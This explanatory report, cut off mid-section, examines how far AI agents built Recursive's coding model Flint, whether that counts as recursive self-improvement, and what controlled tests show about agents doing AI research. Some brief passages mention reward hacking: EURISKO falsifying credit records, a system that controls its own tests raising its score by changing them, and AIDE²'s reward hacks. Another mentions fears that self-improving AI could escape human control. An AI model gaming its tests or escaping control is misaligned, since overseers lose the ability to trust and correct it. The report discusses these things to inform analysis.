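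Recursive hasn't reported a FrontierCode score for Flint. FrontierCode 2.0 came out six days after the model, but Recursive's scores for Flint 1.1 don't include it either. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, a current independent ranking, doesn't use the versions of the tests in Recursive's comparison. It combines FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a test of answering technical questions about code. Newer versions of Terminal-Bench are much harder than the one Recursive used. Cognition reports that Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open scores only 8.0% on version 4.0.

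The gap between models also widens on larger jobs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for unfamiliar projects. The typical request was 148 words, but the typical reference solution changed 471 lines, more than four times the average in the original SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 scored between 32% and 34%. Pigott didn't test Flint, but Recursive tells users to split jobs like these into smaller ones.

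Flint is so small that it is very unlikely to score near the top of FrontierCode 2.0, but size alone doesn't determine a model's score. Cognition raised Inkling-Small's score from 3.2% to 24.0% through further training, without changing its size. The resulting model, SWE-2 Flash, scored slightly higher than a model ten times as large.

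## How much of Flint was built by AI

"Built by AI" can mean that AI wrote the code, ran the experiments, came up with the ideas or set the goals. Recursive's announcement gives good reason to think that agents ran many of the experiments behind Flint and wrote some of its code. The evidence that agents came up with the ideas is weaker, and people appear to have set the goals.

### Code, experiments, ideas and goals

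Code is the easiest contribution to count, but Recursive doesn't say what percentage of Flint's code AI wrote. It does credit the Eureka Machine with the kernels that run Flint on Apple's and Nvidia's chips. By comparison, Anthropic has reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese article about training large models with very few people.

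A percentage would be a poor measure of AI's contribution anyway, because some lines of code matter far more than others. A training program might have 10,000 lines, one of which sets the learning rate, the number that controls how much each training step changes the weights. If agents wrote the other 9,999 lines and a researcher chose the learning rate, AI would have written 99.99% of the code, but a bad choice by the researcher could still have ruined the model.

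Recursive is more specific about experiments. It says the Eureka Machine tested different expert configurations and widths for Flint's design, then searched for ways to compress the finished model. The system's June benchmark results make this easy to believe. But agents can run experiments with very different amounts of independence. Recursive could truthfully say its system explored the widths if an agent trained 50 small models with expert widths from a researcher's list, or if it noticed by itself that expert width matters, chose which 50 widths to try and stopped when the results leveled off.

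The 4-bit output layer, which goes against common practice, is the best evidence that the system produced original ideas, but a search could have found it without much insight. Suppose the software divides Flint into six kinds of parts and can store each kind in either 4 or 16 bits, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A system that tested them all would try the 4-bit output layer, while an engineer might skip it out of habit.

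The distillation stage looks more like an idea, since the system had to add a new step to the compression process. But the language models behind the agents could have learned about distillation from published work, or a researcher could have suggested it. Recursive credits the system with adding the stage without saying where the idea came from.

As for goals, Recursive writes that "we" began by looking for a design that would run faster on local hardware, and it calls the tests on which Flint did well "our target benchmarks". Choosing to build a coding model for laptops influenced most of the later decisions. It made a small number of active parameters attractive, which in turn made the output layer worth compressing. Recursive also calls Flint a practical test of the Eureka Machine, which suggests people chose the project partly to see what the system could do.

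### The evidence for each stage

Recursive describes some stages of Flint's development in much more detail than others. The table lists work as done by people where Recursive writes "we", although the company elsewhere describes its team as "people and agents".

| Stage | What Recursive credits to the Eureka Machine | What Recursive credits to people | How specific the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
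| Goal | Nothing | Aiming for a fast local coding model; choosing the target benchmarks | Clear about the aim, but only "we" and "our" indicate who chose it |
| Data | It "contributed" | Nothing specific | Very vague: no sources, amounts or methods |
| Architecture | Exploring expert configurations and widths | Deciding to look for fewer active parameters | Fairly specific: starting and final sizes, but no list of tested designs |
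| Optimizer and training recipe | It "contributed" | Nothing specific | Very vague: no named optimizer or settings |
| Training run | Contributing to infrastructure | Nothing specific | Very vague: no chips, duration or cost |
| Post-training | Possibly included under "training recipes" | Nothing specific | No separate description |
| Quantization | Compressing the output layer; adding distillation; selecting the data for it | Nothing specific | Specific: a method, a baseline and the final loss of accuracy |
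| Kernels | Writing kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips, including the megakernel | Nothing specific | Specific: named chips, measured speeds and software to download |
| Release | Nothing | Publishing the weights, the rec program and documentation | Clear, but again only from "we" |

Recursive describes in some detail the system's work on architecture, quantization and kernels, which mainly affect Flint's speed and memory. Flint's coding skill depends more on its data and training. For example, new post-training raised Flint's average in six agent setups from 81.6% to 92.0%. But for the original Flint, Recursive credits the system only with contributing to "data" and "training recipes".

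"Built largely by AI" could cover almost any kind of work. An agent that deleted duplicate files from the training data would have contributed, and so would one that decided how much Python, documentation and ordinary English to train the model on. That decision has far more influence on the finished model than removing duplicates.

The lack of detail doesn't mean that the agents did little for Flint's training. Recursive chose local speed as its example, and companies often keep their data and training methods secret so competitors can't copy them. But speed is also easier for an automated system to improve than training data. An agent can time a new kernel in seconds, while it has to train a model to find out whether new data improves coding. The system's success with kernels is therefore only weak evidence that it did equally well with data.

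Outsiders can check the kernels most easily, because anyone with a suitable MacBook can download rec and measure its speed. Nvidia also published its own figure, the 55% speed-up that Constantin reports, although it is an investor in Recursive. These measurements confirm that the kernels are fast, but not that AI wrote them, since a skilled engineer could have written equally fast ones.

Recursive says even less about what its researchers did. They presumably did more than choose a goal and publish the result, since the company employs several well-known specialists in language models. They may have rejected bad proposals, repaired a crashed training run, or told the agents which direction looked promising. If the announcement includes only the system's successes, readers would overestimate how much of the work the system did, even if every sentence were true.

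### Details missing from the announcement

To judge the system's share, outsiders would need several facts that Recursive's announcement doesn't include:

- which language models power the agents. If they are the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI, part of the credit belongs to those models and not to the system Recursive built around them.
- how much computing the agents used, and how much the final training run used. Amazon's $410 million agreement with Recursive covers several years, so it doesn't reveal what Flint cost.
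- how many experiments the system ran. Finding a good design after 20 attempts takes better judgment than finding it after 20,000.
- which ideas failed. A list of failures would show whether the system learned from its mistakes or kept guessing.
- how often people stepped in, and whether they fixed small errors or changed the direction of the work.
- how many people worked on Flint. Recursive had fewer than 30 employees in May. If 30 people had worked on the model for four months, that would be 10 years of one person's work.
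- how well the same team would have done without the system.

Some organizations do publish such numbers. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) describes a September project by Resolution, an AI safety research organization. Its agents translated a 1964 theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Resolution reported that the agents produced roughly 600,000 lines of code in a week, reading about 100 billion tokens and writing 300 million, at an estimated cost of $135,000. A researcher intervened about 30 times.

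That works out to one intervention for every 20,000 lines, or about four a day. The count is imperfect because an intervention could be a one-word approval or a new plan for the whole proof, and Resolution says it reorganized much of the code afterwards. It still shows that the agents worked by themselves for hours at a time. Recursive's announcement contains no information for making a similar estimate.

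### Mirendil-Base and other models that AI helped build

In the same week as Flint's release, the San Francisco startup Mirendil announced Mirendil-Base, a coding model that one researcher built with the help of agents. Mirendil says the work took three and a half months and the computing cost under $10 million. That cost includes the agents' own usage, data processing, small experiments and the final pretraining run, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

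Mirendil divides the credit more clearly than Recursive does. It says agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures, while the researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and intervened when necessary.

The project's rules also barred the researcher and agents from using an existing pretraining framework or code from an earlier project, 凤凰网 reports. They built the training infrastructure, model design, training algorithms and data pipeline themselves, using general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch, though they consulted popular open-source projects as examples. They used only public data, with no synthetic text and no distillation from another model.

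The resulting model is much larger than Flint, with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. Mirendil tested how well it predicts code from seven outside projects. These became public after the model was trained, so it is unlikely to have memorized them. The scores are in bits per byte, the measure from the NanoChat benchmark, and lower is better. A base model is one that has had only pretraining.

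| Model | Kind | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Post-trained | 0.193 |
| Mirendil-Base | Base | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.3 | Post-trained | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Base | 0.243 |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | Base | 0.247 |

Mirendil-Base needed 15% more bits than Kimi K3 and about 9% fewer than DeepSeek's base model. 凤凰网 points out that base models usually do better on this kind of test than post-trained ones, so Mirendil-Base is probably further behind Kimi K3 than the scores suggest, and its lead over GLM-5.3 is less impressive. The comparisons with the other two base models are fairer, though Mirendil-Base specializes in code and they don't. The scores don't measure whether the model can fix a bug.

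凤凰网 says that a model of this size normally takes at least several dozen people. At a salary of $1 million a year each, thirty people would cost $8.75 million for three and a half months, nearly as much as the upper limit on the computing bill. One researcher would cost about $290,000. If the agents really replaced a team of thirty, this rough calculation suggests they cut the total cost almost in half.

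However, the "one researcher" was not an ordinary programmer working alone. Mirendil has about 20 employees, who came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its co-founder Harsh Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research. 凤凰网 concludes that the project hardly lowers the barrier for most people, who have neither $10 million nor the experience to direct such agents.

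Like Recursive, Mirendil profits from the story. On 12 November, three weeks after announcing its model, it said it had raised $1 billion to automate AI research. But it says it hasn't reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, and it doesn't present the model as having built itself, since a person chose the approaches and assessed the results. Two larger versions will also test whether the method works beyond this one case. At the time of the announcement, one was about 80% of the way through training and the other about 19%.

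OpenAI has made narrower claims about its own models. Besides crediting GPT-5.5 with speeding up token generation, it said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, which saved its researchers several weeks. "Helped" is as vague here as in Recursive's announcement, but OpenAI names a single stage and estimates the time saved, which implies a comparison with how long people would have taken.

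### How to measure the system's contribution

It may be impossible to say what percentage of Flint was built by AI, because people and agents depended on each other. Suppose Recursive's researchers built a model that scores 77 points with the Eureka Machine and would have reached only 70 without it, and that the Eureka Machine would have produced nothing without people to give it a goal. Removing the Eureka Machine would lower the score by 7 points, and removing the people would lower it by 77. Those losses add up to 84 points, more than the model scored, so they can't both be shares of the total.

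A more useful question is how much the system improved this team's work, which in the example is 7 points. Recursive could measure this directly by having two equally skilled teams each build a laptop coding model with the same budget, data and deadline. One team would use the Eureka Machine and the other coding agents that anyone can buy. If the second team had no agents, the comparison would overstate the Eureka Machine's contribution by including gains that ordinary tools also provide. Outside judges would compare the two models' speed and test them on coding tasks that neither team had seen.

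Comparing a single pair of teams could still be misleading, because one lucky decision early in training might outweigh everything the system did. Repeating the whole project ten times would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to divide part of the work into small tasks and assign them at random. For example, engineers with ordinary tools could write 20 kernels while the Eureka Machine writes 20 others under the same limits on time and computing.

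Suppose the engineers make their kernels 1.4 times as fast on average and the system makes its kernels 1.6 times as fast, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. The standard error of the difference is:

0.3 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.095

The difference of 0.2 is about twice the standard error, so it probably isn't luck. This approach would work less well for data and training methods, because one decision there affects all the later ones.

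Recursive published one comparison, of how many training steps were needed with the system's distillation stage and with Recursive's own baseline. This measures how good the method is but not how much the system contributed. Recursive's researchers might have thought of the method themselves a week later, in which case the system saved them a week.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues did compare agents with people on a different problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They built agents that propose ideas and run experiments, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. They released their code, so others can examine the agents and try to repeat the result. Building a complete model is a much less tidy problem, but Recursive could run the same kind of comparison on separate parts of it, starting with compression.

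### Arguments for and against Recursive's claim

Recursive's small team went from random weights to a competitive 40-billion-parameter model in under four months, which is a good argument in its favor. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a public guide to training language models, describes how such projects often go wrong. Someone gets 100 H100 chips for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and trains on whatever data is available. Six months later, the model sits unused. A system that tests many options early could help a small team avoid this outcome.

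The company also describes specific choices that fit together, such as the 4-bit output layer and the low number of active parameters. Automated search is well suited to finding unusual combinations like this because it can test options that engineers have learned to avoid. An account from Mirendil, a separate company, adds some support, because if agents can write nearly all the code for a much larger model, they plausibly did much of the work on Flint.

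On the other hand, four months is less remarkable for a model with so few active parameters. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. If Flint trained on 20 trillion tokens, the total would be:

6 × 2.5 billion × 20 trillion = 3 × 10²³ operations

An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 208,000 hours for this, so 1,000 of them would finish in about nine days. Even the 100 chips in Hugging Face's example would finish in just under three months. Recursive didn't say in the announcement how many tokens or chips it used, but a well-funded company could have trained Flint in a small part of the four months.

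It also isn't clear what the company had ready when the four months began. Recursive was about ten months old when it released Flint, and in June it had published the Eureka Machine's results on training small models. "From scratch" rules out starting with another model's weights, but Recursive could still have used training software, cleaned data or kernels from its first six months.

Anyone starting such a project can also build on a lot of public work. For example, NVIDIA publishes a complete Apache-licensed configuration for pretraining a small model. It covers far less than a team would need to build Flint, but it saves some of the routine setup. By the end of June, Willison noted, people could download Ornith's 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts coding model. The Eureka Machine's search for Flint's design started from a baseline of the same size.

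Recursive's staff could have done much with these materials on their own. GV promotes its investment by citing the team's academic research, its leadership of early agent work at OpenAI, and its former chief technology officers of billion-dollar startups. This experience would help explain a good coding model even if the Eureka Machine had contributed little.

The company also has a commercial reason to emphasize the system. When it announced its $650 million in funding, it told investors and customers that self-improving AI would be the "fastest path to superintelligence", as The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports. A good laptop model would support that claim much more if an automated system had built it than if experienced engineers had.

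Recursive could have built Flint without the Eureka Machine, given the public recipes and its expert staff, but this is weak evidence that it did. Recursive spends most of its money on computing for automated research, so it would hardly have left the system idle during its first big project. Its commercial motive is a better reason for caution, because it affects which successes the company reports and whom it credits for them. The same motive gave Recursive a reason to use the system in as many stages as possible, including ones where engineers would have done just as well. The system may have helped with nearly every part of Flint, even if the model would have been almost as good without it.

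## Whether Flint is a case of recursive self-improvement

Flint is not a case of recursive self-improvement under the main definitions. The Eureka Machine improved Flint, which is a separate model, and there is no good evidence that Flint has improved the Eureka Machine. Recursive's chief executive has made almost the same distinction. Flint could still become the first step in such a process if Recursive uses it, or a later model built on it, to do the research for the next model.

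### From Good's argument to programs that rewrite themselves

The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who worked with Alan Turing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the argument that Good made in 1965:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
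3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

Good's machine designs a successor rather than editing its own program, and that successor designs another. The process is recursive because the product of each round does the designing in the next. Flint is the product of the first round, so it would fit this pattern only if it went on to help design a better model. Good also starts from a machine that surpasses every human designer, and Flint falls far short of that.

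The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in a history of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), that Good didn't explain how to build such a machine. He says his own 1987 diploma thesis contained the first concrete algorithms. The thesis used genetic programming, in which software makes random changes to a population of programs and keeps the ones that work best. Normally a person writes the rules for making the changes. Schmidhuber added a second level that evolved those rules, a third that evolved the second level's rules, and so on.

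Schmidhuber's claim to be first is open to dispute. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an introductory survey in Chinese, begins its history in 1981 with EURISKO, a program that improved its own rules of thumb. In an early case of reward hacking, EURISKO also learned to falsify the list of who had made each discovery.

In 1994 Schmidhuber replaced the separate levels with a single program that could change its own learning method. This is risky, because a change that helps today may make the program worse at learning tomorrow. His "success-story algorithm" deals with the risk by checking each change against the program's later record. A change survives only if:

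reward since this change ÷ time since this change > reward since the previous surviving change ÷ time since that one

Suppose a program has earned 200 points in 100 hours, or 2 per hour. It changed itself at hour 60 and has earned 100 points in the 40 hours since, or 2.5 per hour, so the change stays. It changed itself again at hour 90 and has earned 20 points in the 10 hours since, or 2 per hour. That is less than the 2.5 per hour since the first change, so the algorithm undoes the second. The average for the first change covers everything after it, so a change also gets credit for making later changes better.

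Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, from 2003, follows a stricter rule. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will earn more reward than continuing to search. Schmidhuber calls this approach mathematically optimal. The approach is very hard to apply to language models, because people can rarely prove anything useful about how a change will affect a model. For example, Recursive couldn't have proved in advance that Flint would work well with a 4-bit output layer, so it had to compress the layer and run the benchmarks.

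Schmidhuber describes "true RSI" as a learning algorithm that can make any computable change to its own code, inside a framework that keeps only the useful changes. He says this is much more than adjusting a learning method's settings. The Eureka Machine's search over expert widths would therefore probably not qualify, even if the machine had been designing a model for its own use. He also thinks full recursive self-improvement will require self-improving hardware, which software running on rented Amazon servers cannot provide.

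### How AI companies use the term

AI companies mostly use "recursive self-improvement" in Good's sense, of an AI that builds its successor, but they disagree about how close they are to building one. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, Anthropic defines the term as an AI system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. Anthropic stresses that this hasn't happened yet and may never happen.

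*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes three possible futures that Anthropic has considered. In the first, the best human engineers stay ahead of AI. In the second, which Anthropic considers the most likely, AI speeds up software engineering more and more while people keep control of research and development. In the third, AI becomes able to improve itself. The second is a fair description of how Recursive built Flint.

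OpenAI uses the term more freely. The same article quotes it as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems. OpenAI also has an "RSI Index", which evaluates skills such as debugging research systems, speeding up kernels and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. 虎嗅网 warns against taking 57.9% as a measure of progress towards recursive self-improvement, because OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how it weights them. The Eureka Machine's work on kernels and training recipes would count as "early signs" in this sense, but so would similar work at any laboratory that uses coding agents.

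The Japanese company Sakana AI, which has a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement, defines the term more strictly. It uses the term only for when agents write, benchmark and verify the code of the foundation models they run on. It lists this as a later phase of its plan, after AI systems that can do research from start to finish.

Some researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a paper from China that sorts systems into five levels. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI takes over more of it at the higher ones. A scale suits Flint better than a yes-or-no answer because it can include AI that does a lot of the work on a model while people still direct the project.

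### Socher's distinction

Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, gave his definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a talk on 1 July 2026, around the time the company began work on Flint. He said many people already saw RSI in the NanoChat runs, in which agents improve a small model that trains for five minutes. He called the runs "kind of a weak form" and then said they were "not actual RSI", because the system improves "some other AI".

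Socher defines a truly self-improving AI as one that can recognize its own shortcomings, has access to everything it is made from, including its pretraining, reinforcement learning and harness, and updates that whole system in its next version.

An example from Fortune (2026) shows the difference. Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, used Karpathy's autoresearch to improve a model trained on company data. It ran 37 experiments overnight, and Lütke reported a 19% gain in performance. The experiments did not change the agent that ran them, so a second run would have started with a better model but an agent no better at research. Fortune nonetheless describes autoresearch as close to the idea of self-improving AI.

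Flint is a far bigger product than a NanoChat model, but it is still "some other AI" in Socher's sense. The Eureka Machine would have met his definition of recursive self-improvement if, for example, it had detected that its agents kept repeating failed experiments, rewritten the software that stores their results, and trained a new language model for the agents to use those results better. Recursive reports nothing like this in its account of Flint. By Socher's definition, Flint is a large and apparently successful piece of automated research.

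His definition is demanding because it covers the whole system. An agent that improved its own harness but couldn't retrain its language model would not meet it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Such an agent already exists. Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It takes the idea of a program that rewrites itself from Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, but tests each change instead of proving that it will help. The process works as follows:

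1. The system picks an agent from a collection of earlier versions.
2. That agent edits a copy of its own code. It might add a tool for viewing part of a file, or a step that compares several possible repairs before choosing one.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks.
4. If the new agent works, it joins the collection and can make changes of its own.

The system keeps many versions because a mediocre agent sometimes has much better descendants than the current leader. Sakana AI reports that the agents' success rate on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose by 30 percentage points and more than doubled, so it must have started below 30%.

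The language model behind the agents stays the same throughout. An agent can change its harness, meaning its tools, instructions and order of work, but not the model's weights, which determine how well it understands code. This probably limits how far the process can go, because once the tools are good, most of the remaining failures will come from the model, and a better harness can't fix all of those.

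The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agent that makes the improvements, but it changes only the agent's harness, not its weights. The Eureka Machine helped produce a complete set of new weights, but they were for Flint, which programmers use on their laptops, rather than for the system doing the research. A system that trained a better model and then used it for the next round of research would come close to Socher's definition of recursive self-improvement.

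The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved less than the full system, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents as well as at fixing bugs. This kind of evidence is rare. 虎嗅网 describes a more recent system, AIDE², that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions. These versions did better on tasks it hadn't seen during the run and committed fewer reward hacks, but nobody has shown that the later ones were better at making the next one.

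### Four conditions

The definitions overlap enough to yield four conditions:

| Condition | Who requires it | Does Flint's development meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the improving | All of them | Partly |
| AI improves the system that does the improving, by changing it or building its successor | Good, Schmidhuber, Socher, Anthropic | No good evidence |
| Each version is better at making the next | Good, 虎嗅网 | Untested |
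| The process runs without people | Anthropic, Sakana AI | No |

Flint comes closest to meeting the first condition. Recursive credits the Eureka Machine with specific work on the design, compression and kernels, though it doesn't say how much of the project the agents did.

Flint clearly fails the fourth condition, since people worked alongside the agents and seem to have chosen the goal. AIDE² shows that a system can run for days without help on a narrower job, but people still decide what counts as an improvement. 虎嗅网 argues that they should keep doing so, because a system that controls its own tests can raise its score by changing them. If that is right, a sensible developer would never let a system fully meet the fourth condition, and asking how often people have to step in would be more useful than asking whether a system meets it.

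The second condition matters most for Flint because the third depends on it. If Flint plays no part in the research, it can't improve it.

### Whether Flint powers any part of the Eureka Machine

In its account of building Flint, Recursive describes the Eureka Machine's work on Flint but doesn't mention Flint doing any work for the Eureka Machine. The machine was already setting benchmark records in June, four months before Recursive released its first model, so its agents were probably running on other companies' language models then. Recursive hasn't named those models.

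Flint could have helped with the last stages of its own development. Recursive compressed the model and wrote kernels for it after training, when Flint could already write code. But Recursive credits this work to the Eureka Machine as a whole, so there is no way to tell whether Flint wrote any of the code.

One stage used Flint to train Flint. The 4-bit version learned from its own responses, with the 16-bit version as its teacher. The aim was to match the original model, not surpass it, so this stage only resembles self-improvement.

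Work on Flint may have helped the Eureka Machine less directly. The system keeps useful context from its experiments, so it may now have months of results to draw on when it helps build the next model. That would be a real but modest improvement to the system. 虎嗅网 places memory in the earliest of five stages in the history of self-improving AI, before changes to a model's parameters, its feedback, its harness and finally its training data and environment.

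Flint's kernels are less likely to help, because Recursive wrote them for Apple laptops and Nvidia's RTX Spark, while its research system runs on Amazon's cloud. The kernels from the June benchmark would be more useful there, since they were for Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip.

Flint might be useful to the Eureka Machine for small, clearly specified jobs, such as changing one setting in a training program and fixing the resulting error. Automated research involves many such jobs, and Flint takes little compute to run because it has few active parameters. It would be poorly suited to deciding which experiments to run, because it works best when someone else splits a complex job into smaller tasks. A stronger model could do that for it, but the most important research decisions would then still come from that model.

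### How to tell whether the next version is a better researcher

Even if Flint took over some of the research, the gains might not continue. For example, engineers can take a new compiler (a program that turns source code into a form computers can run) that produces faster programs and use it to compile its own source code, which gives them a faster compiler. Repeating the process produces exactly the same program, so the compiler improves itself only once.

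For 虎嗅网, the central question is whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The results for Flint 1.1 don't settle this. The new version did better than the original in Recursive's coding tests, but those tests measure how well a model fixes code for programmers, not how well it does research. Recursive attributes the gain to new post-training, which its engineers or other models could have developed without Flint's help.

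A direct test would give the Eureka Machine the same research task several times, with a different model running its agents each time. Suppose it gets 500 experiments to improve the plain NanoChat program, which scored 1.059 bits per byte. The results might look like this:

- with Flint: 1.000, a gain of 0.059
- with a successor that Flint helped to build: 0.980, a gain of 0.079

If the difference persisted over repeated runs, the successor would be the better researcher. Recursive would also have to build another successor without Flint to show that Flint's help mattered. Without that comparison, the gain might have come entirely from the company's engineers or from stronger outside models.

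The number of experiments and the other agents have to stay the same in both runs. A larger computing budget can produce a better result even if the model is no better at research. If Recursive switched the other agents to a newer model from OpenAI or Anthropic between the runs, the Eureka Machine would improve only because another company had improved its model. This could easily happen by accident, since the leading companies release new models every few months. Whether any gains would grow or shrink from one generation to the next is a separate question.

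### Reactions to Flint and Recursive's "starting point"

Few named researchers seem to have commented publicly on whether Flint counts as recursive self-improvement. Most press coverage linked the model to Recursive's larger ambition without examining the connection. Constantin presented Flint as the company's first step towards AI that improves itself, and added that some researchers, whom he didn't name, fear such AI could escape human control. The DoNews headline that credited "RSI" with training the model came closest to calling Flint a case of self-improvement, though its wording is ambiguous.

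Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press in November, asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. For Flint there are at least three candidates. If the self is Flint, it has done little beyond helping to repair its own compressed weights. If it is the Eureka Machine, it mostly improved something other than itself. If it is Recursive as a whole, including its staff, the company probably did get better at building models, but so does any company that learns from finishing a difficult project. This last reading makes the term too broad to mean much.

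philschmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more optimistic about current systems in general. He considers AI "surprisingly close to a narrow version" of Good's loop, because agents can already study their failures, edit their own tools and instructions, and keep the changes that work. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description well. Flint fits only his further remark that agents are beginning to run experiments that produce better models. On the other side, *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers see a great distance between self-improvement and today's coding agents, which work under engineers who organize the project and judge the results. That describes Flint's development better, as far as Recursive has made it public.

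Recursive doesn't claim to have closed the loop. At the end of its announcement, it says it is "building a research process that improves with each model it produces" and calls Flint "our starting point". This is a fair way to present the model and is consistent with Socher's distinction in July. It is also a more specific promise than the company's talk of superintelligence, because a process that improves with each model would meet the second and third conditions. Flint can't show whether Recursive will keep that promise, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. The first real evidence would be a second model, with a record of which research tasks Flint did for it and how the Eureka Machine performed on the same tasks without Flint.

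## What controlled tests show about AI agents doing AI research

In controlled tests, AI agents are good at improving a training program when they have a clear score to aim for, and poor at finding a new method or settling an open research question. In one 2026 test, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed more than four-fifths of the gap between a tuned training program and the human record. In another test, which required a new training method, it made no real progress.

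### Fewer steps to the same loss

In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published the results of 153 runs by 18 models on a variant of the NanoGPT Speedrun. In the original contest, the fastest program wins, and people can change almost anything except the data. The variant allows changes only to the optimizer and its settings, and the program that needs the fewest training steps wins. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, Bakouch (2026) described the variant as closer to research because it rewards the best method regardless of how long the computer takes. For example, an optimizer that needs 10% fewer steps but takes twice as long per step would lose the original contest and win the variant.

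Each agent worked alone on a machine with eight H200 chips and had no internet access. It started from a program that needed 3,290 steps to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28. The best human entry needed 2,600. Prime Intellect scored the agents by how much of that difference they made up:

share of the gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, so it closed 564 ÷ 690, or 81.7%, of the gap. The table has some of the other results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

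| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result, in steps | Gap closed | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 292 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 963 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 185 |

The percentages may slightly understate the agents' progress. The contest had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps, but the program needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter check. If the human record also needed 40 more steps to pass, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap. But Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after about a day, so the percentages are closer to each model's best performance than to its typical one.

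Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is also less certain than the final scores suggest, because Fable 5 ran three times as long. After 24 hours, the two models were 35 steps apart, which is less than the typical difference of about 54 between two runs of the same model. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, so further improvements were getting harder to find.

Running more experiments wasn't enough to do well. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963, more than Fable 5, but closed less than half as much of the gap. Prime Intellect found that the models mostly had similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single run or attributed a crash to it when their own code was at fault. Grok 4.5 twice missed a useful change because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retested rejected ideas after other parts of the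 program had changed. One late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

Many agents also measured how much the loss varied by chance. In 42 runs, they discovered that even two runs with the same seed give slightly different losses, because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, which makes it possible to compare two programs more precisely by giving them the same seed. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0013 between seeds and 0.0003 when the seed is fixed. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of:

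- with different seeds: √2 × 0.0013 = 0.0018
- with the same seed: √2 × 0.0003 = 0.0004

An improvement of 0.001 would be indistinguishable from noise in the first case and fairly clear in the second. Working this out without being told is a research skill, and it helps explain how an agent could find so many small improvements.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, though. The successful changes all resembled published ones. Bakouch had also noticed in the earlier experiments that agents cleverly combined ideas from different papers but found no new optimizer. It isn't clear whether this is a limit of the models or of the contest, since small adjustments may be the quickest way to save steps.

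### A method the agents had never seen

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, designed InnovationEval to test whether AI models can invent new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results published in October 2026. Epoch chose a recent paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked two models whose training data predated the paper to invent an equally good technique.

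The two models were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, or the equivalent of one graphics chip running for 3,000 hours, which costs thousands of dollars. They had no internet access and had to do the whole project themselves, from thinking of an idea to analyzing the experiments. Owen and Bye compared their results with a strong existing method, the baseline:

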